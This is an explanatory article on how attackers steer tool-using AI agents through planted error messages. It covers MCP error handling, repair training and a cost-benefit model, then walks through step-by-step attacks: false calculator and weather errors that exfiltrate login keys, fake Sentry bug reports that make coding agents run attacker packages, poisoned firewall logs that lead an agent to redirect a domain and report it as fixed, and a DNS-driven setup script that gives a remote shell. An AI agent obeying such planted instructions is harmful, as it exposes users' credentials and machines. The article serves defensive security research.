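# Manipulating Tool-Using AI Models Through Error Messages

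## How an agent reads an error, and how an attacker can use it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a program that searches files or runs commands, reads what comes back, and chooses its next action. Tools often fail, and the agent then usually gets an error message instead of a result. The agent can easily fix many failures using only the message, for example by correcting a date or logging in again. An attacker who can write part of an error message can exploit this habit by adding an instruction, which the agent may follow as if it were another step in fixing the problem.

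### One turn of the loop

The model in an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that runs the tools, manages what the model reads and enforces safety limits while the agent works.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. Bolin counts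 everything from the user's request to the answer as one turn, which could include hundreds of tool calls.

A failed call follows the same loop. The harness appends the error text where the output would have gone, and the model produces its next action from a prompt that now ends with the error. Each new query includes the earlier history, so an error from the third call is normally still in the prompt at the thirtieth, unless the harness has shortened the conversation.

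Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Programs called MCP servers offer the tools, and the agent's side of the connection is the client. The specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), distinguishes protocol errors from tool execution errors. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, for example because it named a tool that does not exist, and clients may keep it from the model. A tool execution error means the tool could not carry out the call, for example because an outside service was down or a date was in the past. The server then returns an ordinary tool result that explains the error in text and sets the flag `isError` to true. Clients should pass these results to the model so that it can correct itself and try again.

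The protocol's designers chose this route deliberately. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal the project has since adopted, gives the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects a departure date in the past. If the server reports this as a protocol error, the model gets no explanation of what was wrong with the date. In that case, the coding tool Cursor typically sent the same invalid request three times. If the server instead returns a sentence that includes the current date, the model picks a future date and the booking succeeds.

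The flag, though, shows only whether the call failed, not who wrote the accompanying text. Patel and Pai (2026) point out in *VATS* that MCP treats successes and errors as equally trusted, unstructured text.

### Roles, and what separates them

Every message in the prompt has a role. OpenAI (2025) lists five for its gpt-oss models:

| Role | What the message holds |
|---|---|
| System | Basic settings, such as the model's knowledge cutoff and how much reasoning to do |
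| Developer | Instructions from whoever built the application, and the list of its tools |
| User | Typically the person's request |
| Assistant | The model's own output, including its tool calls |
| Tool | What a tool returned |

The rows are also in order of priority (an "instruction hierarchy") for when instructions conflict, with tool output at the bottom. Other providers arrange things differently. Claude's interface, for example, has no tool role. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the harness sends tool results back inside a user message, in a block with its own label. An error from a stranger's server therefore arrives in the same type of message as the user's own words.

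Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that the software joins the messages from all roles into one continuous sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and puts special markers and role names at the borders. Nothing in the model's architecture separates these parts. The same attention mechanism, the computation that relates each token to others in the sequence, runs over both the developer's instructions and the text of an error. If a model gives the error less weight, that is because it learned in training what the markers mean.

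### Code, cause and next step

An error message can have up to three parts. The code is a short, fixed identifier, such as 429, which web servers return when a caller has made too many requests. The cause is a description of what went wrong, and the next step is what the reader should do about it. Anthropic's documentation gives "Rate limit exceeded. Retry after 60 seconds." as an example of good practice. In that message, the first sentence is the cause and the second is the next step.

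In conventional software the distinction hardly matters for security, because a programmer decides in advance what the program does on a 429, and the rest of the text goes into a log for a person to read later. An agent has no such fixed branch, so the wording of the error helps determine what it does next.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from the source code of 150 widely used MCP servers. Nearly all gave a cause, and 949, just under a third, also included instructions for what the caller should do next. AI agents labeled the messages using a written codebook, so these figures are approximate. About half of the suggested steps were right only under conditions the server could not observe, such as whether the caller was logged in or had permission to do what the step required. One real message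 includes an instruction to run the server's own login command, which is useful to a developer but not to an agent without a terminal.

The next step an error message suggests can decide whether the task succeeds. Xu and Wu replayed tasks from a standard test of tool use up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and varied only the error text. Five OpenAI models then continued from that point. When the failure was a rate limit and the message ended "Wait before retrying.", the models completed 6% of the tasks on average. They mostly just stopped, although repeating the call immediately would have worked. When the message instead named the call to repeat, they completed 88%.

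When the fault lay in the agent's own call, such as an amount in the wrong format or a missing argument, the models did about equally well whatever the error message contained, presumably because they could identify the mistake without it. The wording made a difference when the agent could not see the cause of the failure, such as an expired login session, a missing permission or a rate limit. These experiments involved no attacker, but they suggest that an attacker would have the most influence in these latter cases, because the agent has the least evidence of its own to check the message against.

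Anthropic advises tool authors to include in error messages what Claude should try next. *Errors*, part of the documentation for the official Model Context Protocol software kit, recommends putting the recovery hint in the text because the model has nothing else to work with. An honest author who follows this advice puts an instruction to the model inside a tool result. An attacker can put an instruction in the same place, in the same grammatical form. The other parts of an error give an attacker less room, because a code is too short to carry an instruction, and a false cause can mislead the model but leaves it to choose the remedy.

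### From indirect prompt injection to error-message injection

The general form of this attack is older than most of today's agents. Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to get a chatbot to break its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker with no access to the conversation can leave text where the application will later retrieve it, such as on a web page or in an email or code repository. For instance, they found that text on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had the page open, even if the user couldn't see the text. They argued that such applications blur the line between data and instructions, which makes processing untrusted text similar to running untrusted code.

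In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. Error-message injection is a form of this attack in which the instructions arrive in an error message or error report.

Patel and Pai argue that there is reason to treat errors separately from web pages and emails. An agent can summarize a web page without doing anything the page suggests, but a failed call leaves the task unfinished, so the agent has to interpret the error and try something. They also hypothesize that errors put a model into a "corrective reasoning mode" in which it is less suspicious than usual, though they concede that the existence of a distinct mode is still speculative. The basic worry does not depend on such a mode, because after any failure the model has to find an action that will get the task moving again, and an attacker can use the error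 message to suggest one.

Researchers measure the problem with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. Careful researchers don't count a model's mere claim that it complied. Hofer and colleagues, for example, inspect the environment after each run to check whether the action happened, such as an email being sent. The recovery rate is the share of failed calls after which the agent still completes the user's task. Xu and Wu judge this by comparing the state of every service at the end of the turn with the state a correct run would have left.

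Neither rate is very informative alone. An agent that gives up at every error has an attack success rate of zero, which is the best possible score, but its recovery rate is also zero. An agent can also carry out the attacker's action and then finish the user's task, so a completed task doesn't show that nothing went wrong.

### A project that will not install

Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a project from a public code repository. The agent runs the install command, which fails. The tool result contains an exit code that signals failure, a sentence reporting that a settings file is missing, and another naming a command that will create the file. The agent runs that command and repeats the installation, which now works. Everyone involved was honest, and the agent was right to follow the message.

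When the agent chose to run the second command, it had the user's request, its own earlier call, and a marker identifying the text as the result of that call. It could check some of the message, for example by listing the folder to confirm that the settings file was missing. It could also search the project's documentation for the command.

The agent had no record of who wrote the sentence. It may have been the installer's developer, anyone who contributed a script to the repository, or whoever runs a remote server whose reply the installer printed. The marker identifies the tool that returned the text, not the person who wrote it.

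Standard software routinely mixes these sources. When code inside an MCP tool throws an exception (the usual way for a program to signal a failure), the official kit catches it and turns the exception's message into the text of the tool result. Anthropic's tool runner does the same. The model therefore receives a message from a library inside the tool in the same form as one that the tool's author wrote for it. A single error message can also contain text from several people. In a harmless example from the MCP kit's documentation, a tool for reading notes receives a request for a note that does not exist, and its error message lists the notes that do. The tool's author wrote the sentence, but in a shared notebook other people would have chosen the names in the list.

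Checking the cause of an error is of limited help. An attacker who controls a script in the repository can make the installation really fail by leaving out the settings file. The agent can then confirm that the file is missing, but this doesn't show whether the suggested command is safe. An honest message differs from a hostile one in what that command does. The agent may be able to read the command's code before running it, but if the command downloads more code when it runs, there may be little to read.

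Developers train models to get failed commands working, and users want them to. An agent that ignored error messages would stop at the missing settings file or submit the same rejected date three times, but one that runs whatever command an error message supplies can be steered by anyone who can insert a sentence into that message. Honest and hostile sentences can have the same form and even report the same true cause, so the designer cannot count on the model to tell them apart by reading more carefully.

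## Why models learn to do what error messages say

Language models don't automatically make good use of error messages. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that showing six small instruction-tuned models a failed tool call and its error made them more likely to make the same call again. They repeated it word for word in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the prompt. Larger models can have a similar problem. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observed that Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters often resubmitted the same program despite feedback pointing out its errors.

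Developers use repair training, which rewards a model for getting failed code, commands, configurations or tool calls to work. This makes agents more useful, but there are good reasons to think it also makes them easier to manipulate, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Learning to repair code

The simplest method, self-debugging, involves no training. The harness runs the model's program against some tests. If any fail, it sends the model the original task, the failed program and the error message, and asks for another attempt. This continues until the tests pass or the attempts run out. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) reports a small trial of this kind with the coding agent Aider. For most models, one round of running the tests and rewriting the code brought the share of programs that were both correct and secure above 90%.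 The feedback came from the benchmark's own unit tests, so it was about as reliable as feedback can be.

Some of the benefit of self-debugging comes just from having more attempts. Gehring and colleagues compared three successive attempts at a problem, with errors shown in between, to three independent attempts. On difficult competitive programming problems, the 8B Llama model solved 10.5% with errors and 11.8% without. GPT-4o also did slightly worse with errors.

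Their own method, reinforcement learning from execution feedback (RLEF), makes a successful repair the thing that earns the reward:

1. The model writes a program to solve a problem.
2. The harness runs it on a set of public tests. If any fail, the harness adds the results to the conversation and asks for a new program, up to three programs in total.
3. Once a program passes the public tests, or the attempts run out, the harness runs the last program on private tests as well.
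4. The model receives a reward of 1 if every test passes and −1 if any fails, with a penalty of 0.2 for a response that contains no valid code. The training algorithm then makes the responses that led to high rewards more likely.

After this training, the 70B model solved 40.1% of the test problems, up from 27.5%, and the 8B model solved 16.0%, up from 10.5%. Gehring and colleagues also trained both models on the same problems without showing them any errors. When these models were tested with errors, the 70B model solved 32.9% and the 8B model 10.9%. So more than half of the larger model's improvement, and nearly all of the smaller one's, came from practice at repair rather than programming.

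More recent methods try to reward useful failures too. *MURPHY* (2025) builds on a common algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. MURPHY gives each failed program several follow-up attempts that include the error text, and then passes the best score back to the original program. If r(v) is the score of program v, its adjusted score is

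r̃(v) = max( r(v), the highest r̃ among the repairs of v ).

For example, a program that passes a fifth of its tests gets a score of 0.2, but if one of its repairs passes them all, the score rises to 1. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained this way, solved 45% of a set of short Python exercises on its first attempt and 62% when it could revise its work twice using test feedback. Across several models and benchmarks, the method beat the best earlier ones by up to 6 percentage points.

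Rewarding a model for fixing its errors can also make it depend on feedback. *MusaCoder* (2026), a paper on training models to write code for graphics processors, warns that rewarding only the final or best attempt would encourage weak first attempts followed by heavy reliance on error reports. Its training method therefore ties the reward to the quality of the first attempt. The concern was wasted time rather than security, but a model that relies on error reports to finish its work is also more exposed to manipulation by whoever writes them.

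### Learning to recover from failed tool calls

Failed tool calls are common. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, examined 42,920 sessions with a coding agent at Meta and found that the agent repeatedly failed to use its tools correctly in 14% of them. They built a system in which a second model monitors the session and inserts corrective guidance into the conversation, hidden from the user. A model judged that the agent recovered in 2,386 of the 2,604 sessions where the system intervened once to correct a tool-call failure. The intervention involved no new training, and it shows how readily a stuck agent changes course in response to text that appears partway through a task.

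Other researchers train the model itself. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused tool failures, such as timeouts, and collected more than 50,000 records of runs annotated with how to recover. Fine-tuning on these records raised the recovery rate from 24% to 90%, and most of the skill carried over to tools not in the training data. But when Gehring and colleagues fine-tuned their 70B model on records of its own successful runs, it did no better on the test problems. One plausible reason is that PALADIN's data included expert demonstrations of recovery, though the studies also used different tasks and measures.

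*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group fails, because all the scores are the same. Fission-GRPO turns each failure into a new exercise. If a tool call has the wrong format, the model gets a standard error message. If the content is wrong, a second model, which is given the correct call, writes a realistic error that describes the fault without revealing the answer. The first model then makes a new group of attempts from that point, and training reinforces the better ones.

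On a standard test of tool use, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 28.75% before training, 42.75% after ordinary GRPO and 46.75% after the new method. The recovery rate rose by 5.7 points. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the tailored errors with one generic message, the score was 44%, so most of the extra improvement depended on informative error text, which gave the model more to gain from paying attention to it.

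*The Cost of Failure* (2026) builds tool failures directly into the calculation of which attempts to reinforce, rather than just adding a small bonus for valid calls. In all six combinations of model and task, this method had the highest overall accuracy of those compared. The trained agents usually made fewer errors, and were also more likely to finish the task after making one.

The error messages in these training methods accurately report what went wrong. They come from running the model's own code, from failures that the researchers planted, or from a simulator that has the correct answer. *MURPHY* notes that running code provides clean feedback, and lists noisier feedback as future work. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), which trains models to diagnose a failed call explicitly before repairing it, says that deployed agents may face conditions its training data doesn't cover,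 including noisy tool outputs. Training like this never exposes a model to error messages written to harm its user.

The claim that repair training encourages obedience assumes that a model that learns to use diagnoses will also follow instructions that appear beside them. Most of the errors in repair training describe a cause, such as a failed test or an invalid value, and leave the model to find the remedy, whereas an attacker's error works mainly by telling the model what to do next. A model could learn to use a stack trace without learning to run whatever command a message recommends. Repair training can even encourage checking. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the trained model searched for a missing file before trying again, while the untrained one kept repeating invalid calls. Still, the assumption seems likely to hold, because instructions in genuine error messages usually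 help.

### When following an error pays

A simple calculation shows why honest training errors are a problem. Suppose that a model cannot tell honest next steps from hostile ones, so that it has to follow all of them or none. Let A be the average gain from following an honest next step, compared with reading only the cause. Let L be the loss from obeying a hostile one, and q the share of next steps that are hostile when the agent is in use. The average payoff from following is then

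(1 − q)A − qL.

This is positive when A is greater than q(A + L), which means that following pays only while

q < A / (A + L).

As an illustration, suppose gains and losses are measured in completed tasks. If following an honest step raises the chance of completing the task by 30 percentage points (A = 0.3), and one successful attack does as much damage as 30 failed tasks (L = 30), the limit is 0.3/30.3, or about 1%. These numbers are invented, and the limit depends heavily on L. If an attack does only as much damage as three failed tasks, the limit is about 9%. If it exposes a company's customer data and does as much damage as 300 failed tasks, the limit is 0.1%.

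Xu and Wu's experiments provide some evidence about A, which we can estimate as the recovery rate when the message named the repair minus the rate when it gave only the cause. The last column below combines this estimate with the invented loss of 30.

| Type of failure | Recovery with cause only | Recovery with repair named | A | Limit on q if L = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | 5% | 88% | 0.83 | 2.7% |
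| Missing permission | 0% | 53% | 0.53 | 1.7% |
| Expired credentials | 82% | 84% | 0.02 | 0.07% |
| Fault in the agent's own call (average of four types) | 86.5% | 87% | 0.005 | 0.02% |
| All seven types, weighted equally | 62% | 82% | 0.20 | 0.7% |

The average of 0.20 is close to the illustrative 0.3, but the benefit varies widely between failures. The next step helps a great deal after a rate limit or a missing permission and adds almost nothing for the other five types. Differences of a few points are too small to take seriously, and the figure for rate limits is probably too high for real services, where an immediate retry may fail. Real agents also won't meet the seven types equally often.

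A model that can partly tell the two kinds of message apart can tolerate more attacks. Suppose it refuses a share d of hostile next steps, but also wrongly refuses a share f of honest ones. The limit becomes

q < (1 − f)A / [ (1 − f)A + (1 − d)L ].

With the same A and L, a model that refuses 90% of hostile steps and 20% of honest ones breaks even when about 7% of steps are hostile, instead of 1%. So even imperfect caution helps a lot once there are attackers.

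In training, however, q is normally zero, so the payoff is just (1 − f)A. The model loses reward when it refuses an honest step and gains nothing from being able to recognize a hostile one. Training therefore pushes f toward zero without raising d, and rewards the model for following every plausible next step.

Adding a few hostile errors to the training data would not fix this unless the reward also included L. In RLEF, for instance, the reward depends almost entirely on whether the final program passes its tests. A model in a similar setup that sent a password to an attacker would still receive the full reward if its program passed every test.

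*RAISED* (2026) reports that models trained to resist injection sometimes skip a step that the user's task requires, especially when a tool's output is what points to that step. In the terms above, existing defenses raise both d and f. The paper also reports that adding training cases in which the model has to act on legitimate guidance from a tool reduced this side effect.

### Has anyone tested the causal claim?

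Attacking the same model before and after repair training would test whether the training makes it more likely to follow instructions in hostile error messages. No published study appears to have done this, so the link is an inference from how the training works.

The closest evidence comes from Gehring and colleagues, who gave their models feedback from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. With this feedback, the trained models fixed far fewer of their mistakes, which shows that they depend on what the error text contains. But a model with no useful information would also do badly, so the result doesn't show that a false message would steer them.

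*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) examine the broader safety risk that teaching a model to act as an agent undoes some of its earlier training. But both study harmful requests from the user, and a model could become worse at refusing those without becoming more willing to obey a stranger's instruction in a tool result.

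*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also looks at harmful requests, comparing twelve released versions of the 7B OLMo 3 model from different stages of training. On one benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers 39% of the time. In the ordinary chat branch, this rate fell to 3.0% after fine-tuning on examples, rose after training on preferences between answers, and fell again to 3.9% after reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model less safe. The versions differ in training data as well as training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one method.

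The opposite effect is better supported. *TRACER* (2026) reports that training one small model on hostile tool output cut the success rate of attacks on it from 59% to 15%. That fits the calculation above, in which a model learns caution only if its training includes attacks, but it doesn't show how much of the original 59% was due to repair training.

Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. Hofer and colleagues suggest a tradeoff in which models that are better at following instructions and using tools are also more susceptible to injection. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and claims that strict alignment training makes strong models treat hostile tool rules as binding. However, its main experiments used two strong models and did not compare either with a version from before that training. Xu and Wu found that newer models were more likely to follow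 harmless next steps, which is consistent with these claims, but newer models differ from older ones in many ways.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyzes about 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models in a large public competition, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A model's family and training method predicted its robustness better than its raw capability did, which gives some reason to doubt that greater capability by itself makes a model an easier target. Training clearly matters, but the competition could not show which part of it was responsible for the differences in robustness.

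### Other reasons a model might comply

Repair training may not be needed to explain the behavior. Developers train nearly all chat models to follow instructions, and a model could apply that habit to any instruction it reads, including one in an error message. The habit may even begin in pretraining. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that models without instruction tuning still tended to obey commands such as "append" or "rewrite", and attributes this to tutorials and sites like Stack Overflow in the pretraining data. Those sites have many pages where one person posts an error and another replies with a command that fixes it. A model could learn from these pages to associate errors with commands before any repair training.

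General instruction-following can't fully explain why models do what error messages say, either. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023) found that neither a model's size nor its skill at following instructions necessarily predicted how well it resisted injection. Less robust models tended to focus too much on the end of the prompt. A new error message comes at the end of the prompt, so its position alone could give it some influence, though the same is true of a successful tool result.

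Models may also obey error messages because they defer to text that sounds official. This is close to Patel and Pai's unproven hypothesis that errors carry "implicit authority". Their results suggest that an official tone is not enough by itself, because adding details such as a department name or a compliance policy to a hostile error helped the attack only against models already inclined to comply.

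Finally, the model may follow the next step because it looks like a sensible way to finish the task. A careful human might do the same in the earlier example of the missing settings file. Xu and Wu's results partly support this explanation. When credentials had expired, agents recovered 81% of the time if the message wrongly named one of their other tools, and 82% of the time if it gave only the cause, so they were evidently not just following the last sentence of the message.

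In the rate-limit trials, the agents recovered 5% of the time when the message gave only the cause, and 66% of the time when it also gave a wrong step that named a tool they had, even though that step could not have fixed the problem. Its main effect was probably to keep the agents working instead of stopping, after which some of them tried the original call again. If that is right, a next step can influence an agent in two ways that an attacker could exploit. It can suggest a particular action, and it can persuade the agent that some action is possible.

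Relevance is the hardest of these explanations to dismiss because it would apply even to an agent with no bad habits. It is also compatible with the others. A reasonable guess is that pretraining and instruction tuning make models willing to act on a relevant command, and repair training makes them more persistent in looking for one. How much each contributes is unknown.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

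Researchers could find out by training four copies of one model for the same amount of computing time. The first would practice repairing code and tool calls using genuine error messages. The second would work on the same problems, with the same final tests, but never see an error message, as in Gehring and colleagues' comparison. The third would receive general training in following instructions. The fourth would practice repair with some malicious error messages included, and would lose reward for obeying them.

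The researchers would then attack every copy, and the original model, at regular intervals during training. Each attack would aim at the same harmless stand-in for an attacker's action, such as sending a marked file to a test address. Only the surrounding text would change. The instruction would appear either in an error or in a successful result, in official or plain language, and either as a plausible fix or as something unrelated to the task. That gives eight versions of each attack, and the explanations predict different patterns:

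| Explanation | Expected pattern of compliance |
|---|---|
| Repair training | Rises more in the copy that practices repair than in the copy that never sees errors, especially for instructions in errors |
| General instruction-following | Rises most in the copy trained on instructions, about equally for errors and successful results |
| Deference to official text | Higher for official language in every copy, including the original model |
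| Relevance to the task | Higher for plausible fixes in every copy, including the original model |

More than one of these patterns could appear at once, and the experiment would measure the size of each. If the break-even argument is right, the fourth copy should learn to resist hostile errors without losing much of its recovery rate.

The main complication is that training changes other abilities at the same time. A small model may fail to carry out an attack because it can't manage the tool calls, and then appear to become more gullible as it becomes more competent. To rule this out, researchers would also have to measure how often each copy completes the same action when the user asks for it. Training can also weaken an ability. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a public series of OLMo 3 checkpoints through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning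 on code, and finds that the model's accuracy at recalling obligations from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%. A model that loses track of what it is supposed to do could become easier to divert for reasons unrelated to error messages.

Researchers could start by attacking those public checkpoints, which would require no training. The results would not settle the question, because reinforcement learning on code does not always involve showing the model its errors. The full experiment would help anyone deciding how to defend an agent. If repair training is the main cause, developers can add hostile errors to that training and penalize the model for obeying them. If relevance is the main cause, training will help less, because an attacker can always write a relevant fix.

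## Finding out who can write the errors an agent reads

Most people who build agents can't control how the underlying model was trained, but they choose the agent's tools and can find out who writes the text those tools return. TechSpective (2026) reports that Barak Sternberg, who runs the security company Tenet, recommends mapping where your agents operate, what data they handle and how much of it comes from outside, starting with the tools that read public data.

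For error messages, such a map needs to record where each tool's errors come from, who can influence their wording, and what the agent could do after reading them. Demonstrations by three groups of security researchers show that it is easy to get wrong who can influence the wording.

### False errors from a calculator and a weather service

*Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025) describes two attacks developed at CyberArk, a security company. The first uses an MCP server that offers a calculator with a harmless description. When the agent asks for a sum, the tool can return a false error with an instruction to put a private login key into a spare field of the call. The agent reads the key using a file tool from another server and calls the calculator again with the key included. The calculator then returns the correct sum, so the user sees a calculation that worked.

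Anyone who read the calculator's code could find the planted text, but the second attack leaves nothing in the tool to find. A weather tool sends a date to an outside web service and returns the response, as many legitimate tools do. The attacker runs that service and uses a false error message to claim that the request must include the key. When the agent retries with the key, the service returns a temperature. Kosman points out that the attacker could have the service behave normally during development and send the false error only in production.

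The weather attack is arguably more worrying than the calculator attack. A calculator server running on the user's own machine can often open the key file itself, unless something restricts its access. A remote weather service cannot, so the false error gives its operator a way to reach the file through the agent.

In Kosman's sample code, both tools return the false error as an ordinary result, so neither result would carry MCP's error flag. The weather service marks its reply as a failed request, but the tool passes on only the text. A defense that examined only flagged errors would miss both attacks. Kosman gives no success rate for either attack.

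### False bug reports in Sentry

Sentry collects error reports from running applications. Some of those applications run in a visitor's browser, so the website's public code has to include an address and key for sending reports, called a Data Source Name (DSN). Anyone who has the DSN can submit reports but can't use it to read existing ones. Many developers connect a coding agent to Sentry through an MCP server and ask the agent to fix whatever is broken.

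Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), published on June 9, describes how an attacker can exploit this arrangement:

1. The attacker copies the DSN from the website's code.
2. The attacker uses it to report a crash that never happened. The report includes a recommended fix, formatted like Sentry's own guidance.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to look into the errors in Sentry.
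4. The agent retrieves the false report, takes the fix for a normal diagnostic step and runs the command in it with the developer's permissions.
5. The command downloads and runs a package that the attacker has published.

That package could steal cloud credentials and access tokens for private code. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that the package used in the tests belonged to Tenet, which said it collected limited metadata and no secrets.

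The attacker controls more of the report than a developer might expect. Muncaster (2026) explains in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the planted formatting went into some field names as well as the error message. Someone checking the integration could easily assume that outsiders supply only the values and that Sentry supplies the field names.

As in Kosman's examples, MCP's error flag would not help, because the tool call succeeded. The agent asked for a list of reports and received one.

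### What Tenet's figures measure

Tenet found 2,388 organizations with exposed DSNs that would accept a false report. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, adds that the count came from passive reconnaissance and that 71 of the organizations have websites among the top million. An attacker might not be able to break into all of them, because the attack also requires that someone at the organization has connected an agent to Sentry, lets it run commands, and asks it about errors while the false report is listed.

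Tenet also saw more than 100 agents act on planted errors. It describes this as controlled testing, but it reports confirmed cases at organizations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, so at least some of the tests seem to have reached machines outside Tenet's laboratory.

The most widely repeated figure is an 85% success rate, but accounts differ on what it measures. Callahan gives it as the rate against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in controlled tests, and reports the 100 or more agents separately. Muncaster applies it to several popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. A different article with the same main title, *Agentjacking* (2026), gives it as the share of attack attempts that succeeded against more than 100 copies of those three agents in tests. Callahan's later report, *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (2026), gives it as the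 rate across more than 100 organizations.

The first version is the most plausible, because calculating a success rate requires counting failures, which Tenet could do in its own laboratory. At another organization, Tenet would know when an agent ran its package, but probably not when an agent read the report and ignored it. So the 85% is most likely the share of laboratory attempts in which the agent, probably Claude Code, ran the planted command. None of these accounts gives the number of attempts, and 17 successes out of 20 would be much weaker evidence than 850 out of 1,000.

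Nobody outside Tenet appears to have replicated the result, and Tech Jack Solutions noted that the 85% and the 2,388 were both the company's own figures, not independently reproduced. Tenet also sells security for AI agents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) covered its commercial launch on June 17, eight days after the date on the post. These are reasons to be cautious about the 85% rate, but the route into the agent's prompt is easier to believe because Sentry itself documents that DSNs are public.

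SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes further attacks that Tenet presented in August. In one, the attacker sends a website a request containing instructions. The firewall, run by the web traffic company Cloudflare, blocks the request and logs it word for word. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked request, the agent follows the instructions, points the organization's domain at an address the attacker controls, and reports the issue as resolved. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. Another attack uses a public key to plant false alerts in the monitoring service Datadog, and Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys online. These results suggest that the problem extends well beyond Sentry, but they come from the same company, so they aren't independent replication.

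### Sentry's reply, and a warning that did not work

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on June 3. By Tenet's account, as Callahan relays it, Sentry acknowledged the findings the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible." It added a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's tests. *Agentjacking* notes that, as of mid-June, Tenet was the only source for this exchange and Sentry had made no statement of its own.

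Sentry has a point, because a visitor's browser must be able to report a crash, and a website cannot keep secret a key that every visitor's browser downloads. Sentry therefore cannot reliably tell a real crash from an invented one, and an attacker can get around a filter for one string by changing the wording. This explains why Sentry accepts false reports, but it is a weaker excuse for passing them to agents without clearly separating Sentry's words from the sender's, because Sentry knows which fields the sender filled in.

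Tenet also put detailed instructions to ignore untrusted data into system prompts and skills (reusable sets of instructions for an agent), but agents still ran the planted command. Sternberg said in the TechSpective interview that the agent sees the fix as its own conclusion, not as something an outsider supplied, so the warning never seems to apply. That would fit the idea that models follow a next step because it looks relevant to the task, but Tenet did not design its tests to establish the cause.

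The result shows that a warning is not enough, but the coverage doesn't compare success rates with and without one, so warnings may still help. Tenet evidently sees some value in them, since its free security settings for Claude Code and Cursor include an instruction to treat tool output as untrusted. Callahan's later report, however, describes the settings' main protection as a block on network connections not approved in advance.

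### A setup error with nothing hostile in it

The command in Tenet's false report came from someone with no connection to the project, which was at least a clue that something was wrong. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) removed that clue in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. They work with 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI systems, and wanted to know whether an attacker could take over a developer's machine through a public code repository that looked entirely normal.

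Their repository contains a small software package and some setup notes. The package won't run until someone initializes it. Anyone who tries to use it before then gets an error that explains the problem and gives the initialization command, as happens with many legitimate packages.

A developer gives Claude Code the link and asks it to get the project running. The agent installs the required packages, tries to use the program and gets the error. It then runs the named command, which starts a setup script. The script looks up a text record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of addresses, and executes whatever the record contains. The attacker controls that record. In the demonstration, the record held a command that gave the attacker a remote command line on the developer's machine, with all the developer's permissions. The developer saw two lines of output reporting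 a normal setup.

The hostile code was never in the repository, and the attacker could replace it at any time by editing the DNS record. Hall and Engelbrecht's conclusion that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack seems too strong, because the setup script contains a line that downloads text and runs it as a command. A careful reviewer would question that line whatever the text turned out to be.

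This is a single demonstration with no success rate. It also doesn't show that the error was necessary, because the same command was in the project's setup notes, which the agent had read. To find out how much the error contributed, researchers would need a controlled experiment that puts the same instruction in different places.

### What each attacker needed

The attacks differ in how much the attacker has to control, and in how suspicious the error would look to a careful reader.

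| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the victim must do | Is the instruction visibly hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosman's calculator | The code of an MCP server | Install the server | Yes. A sum does not require a private key |
| Kosman's weather service | A web service that an honest tool calls | Use the tool | Yes, for the same reason |
| Tenet Security's false bug report | A package in a public registry, and a DSN copied from a website | Ask an agent to investigate errors in Sentry | Partly. The command runs an unfamiliar package, but looks like official advice |
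| Hall and Engelbrecht's repository | A public repository and a DNS record | Ask an agent to set up the project | No. The error names the project's own setup command |

Tenet's attacker needs the least, because anyone can publish a package or copy a DSN, and the victim doesn't have to install or download anything from the attacker beforehand. Kosman's calculator and the 0DIN repository depend on persuading someone to use a stranger's software.

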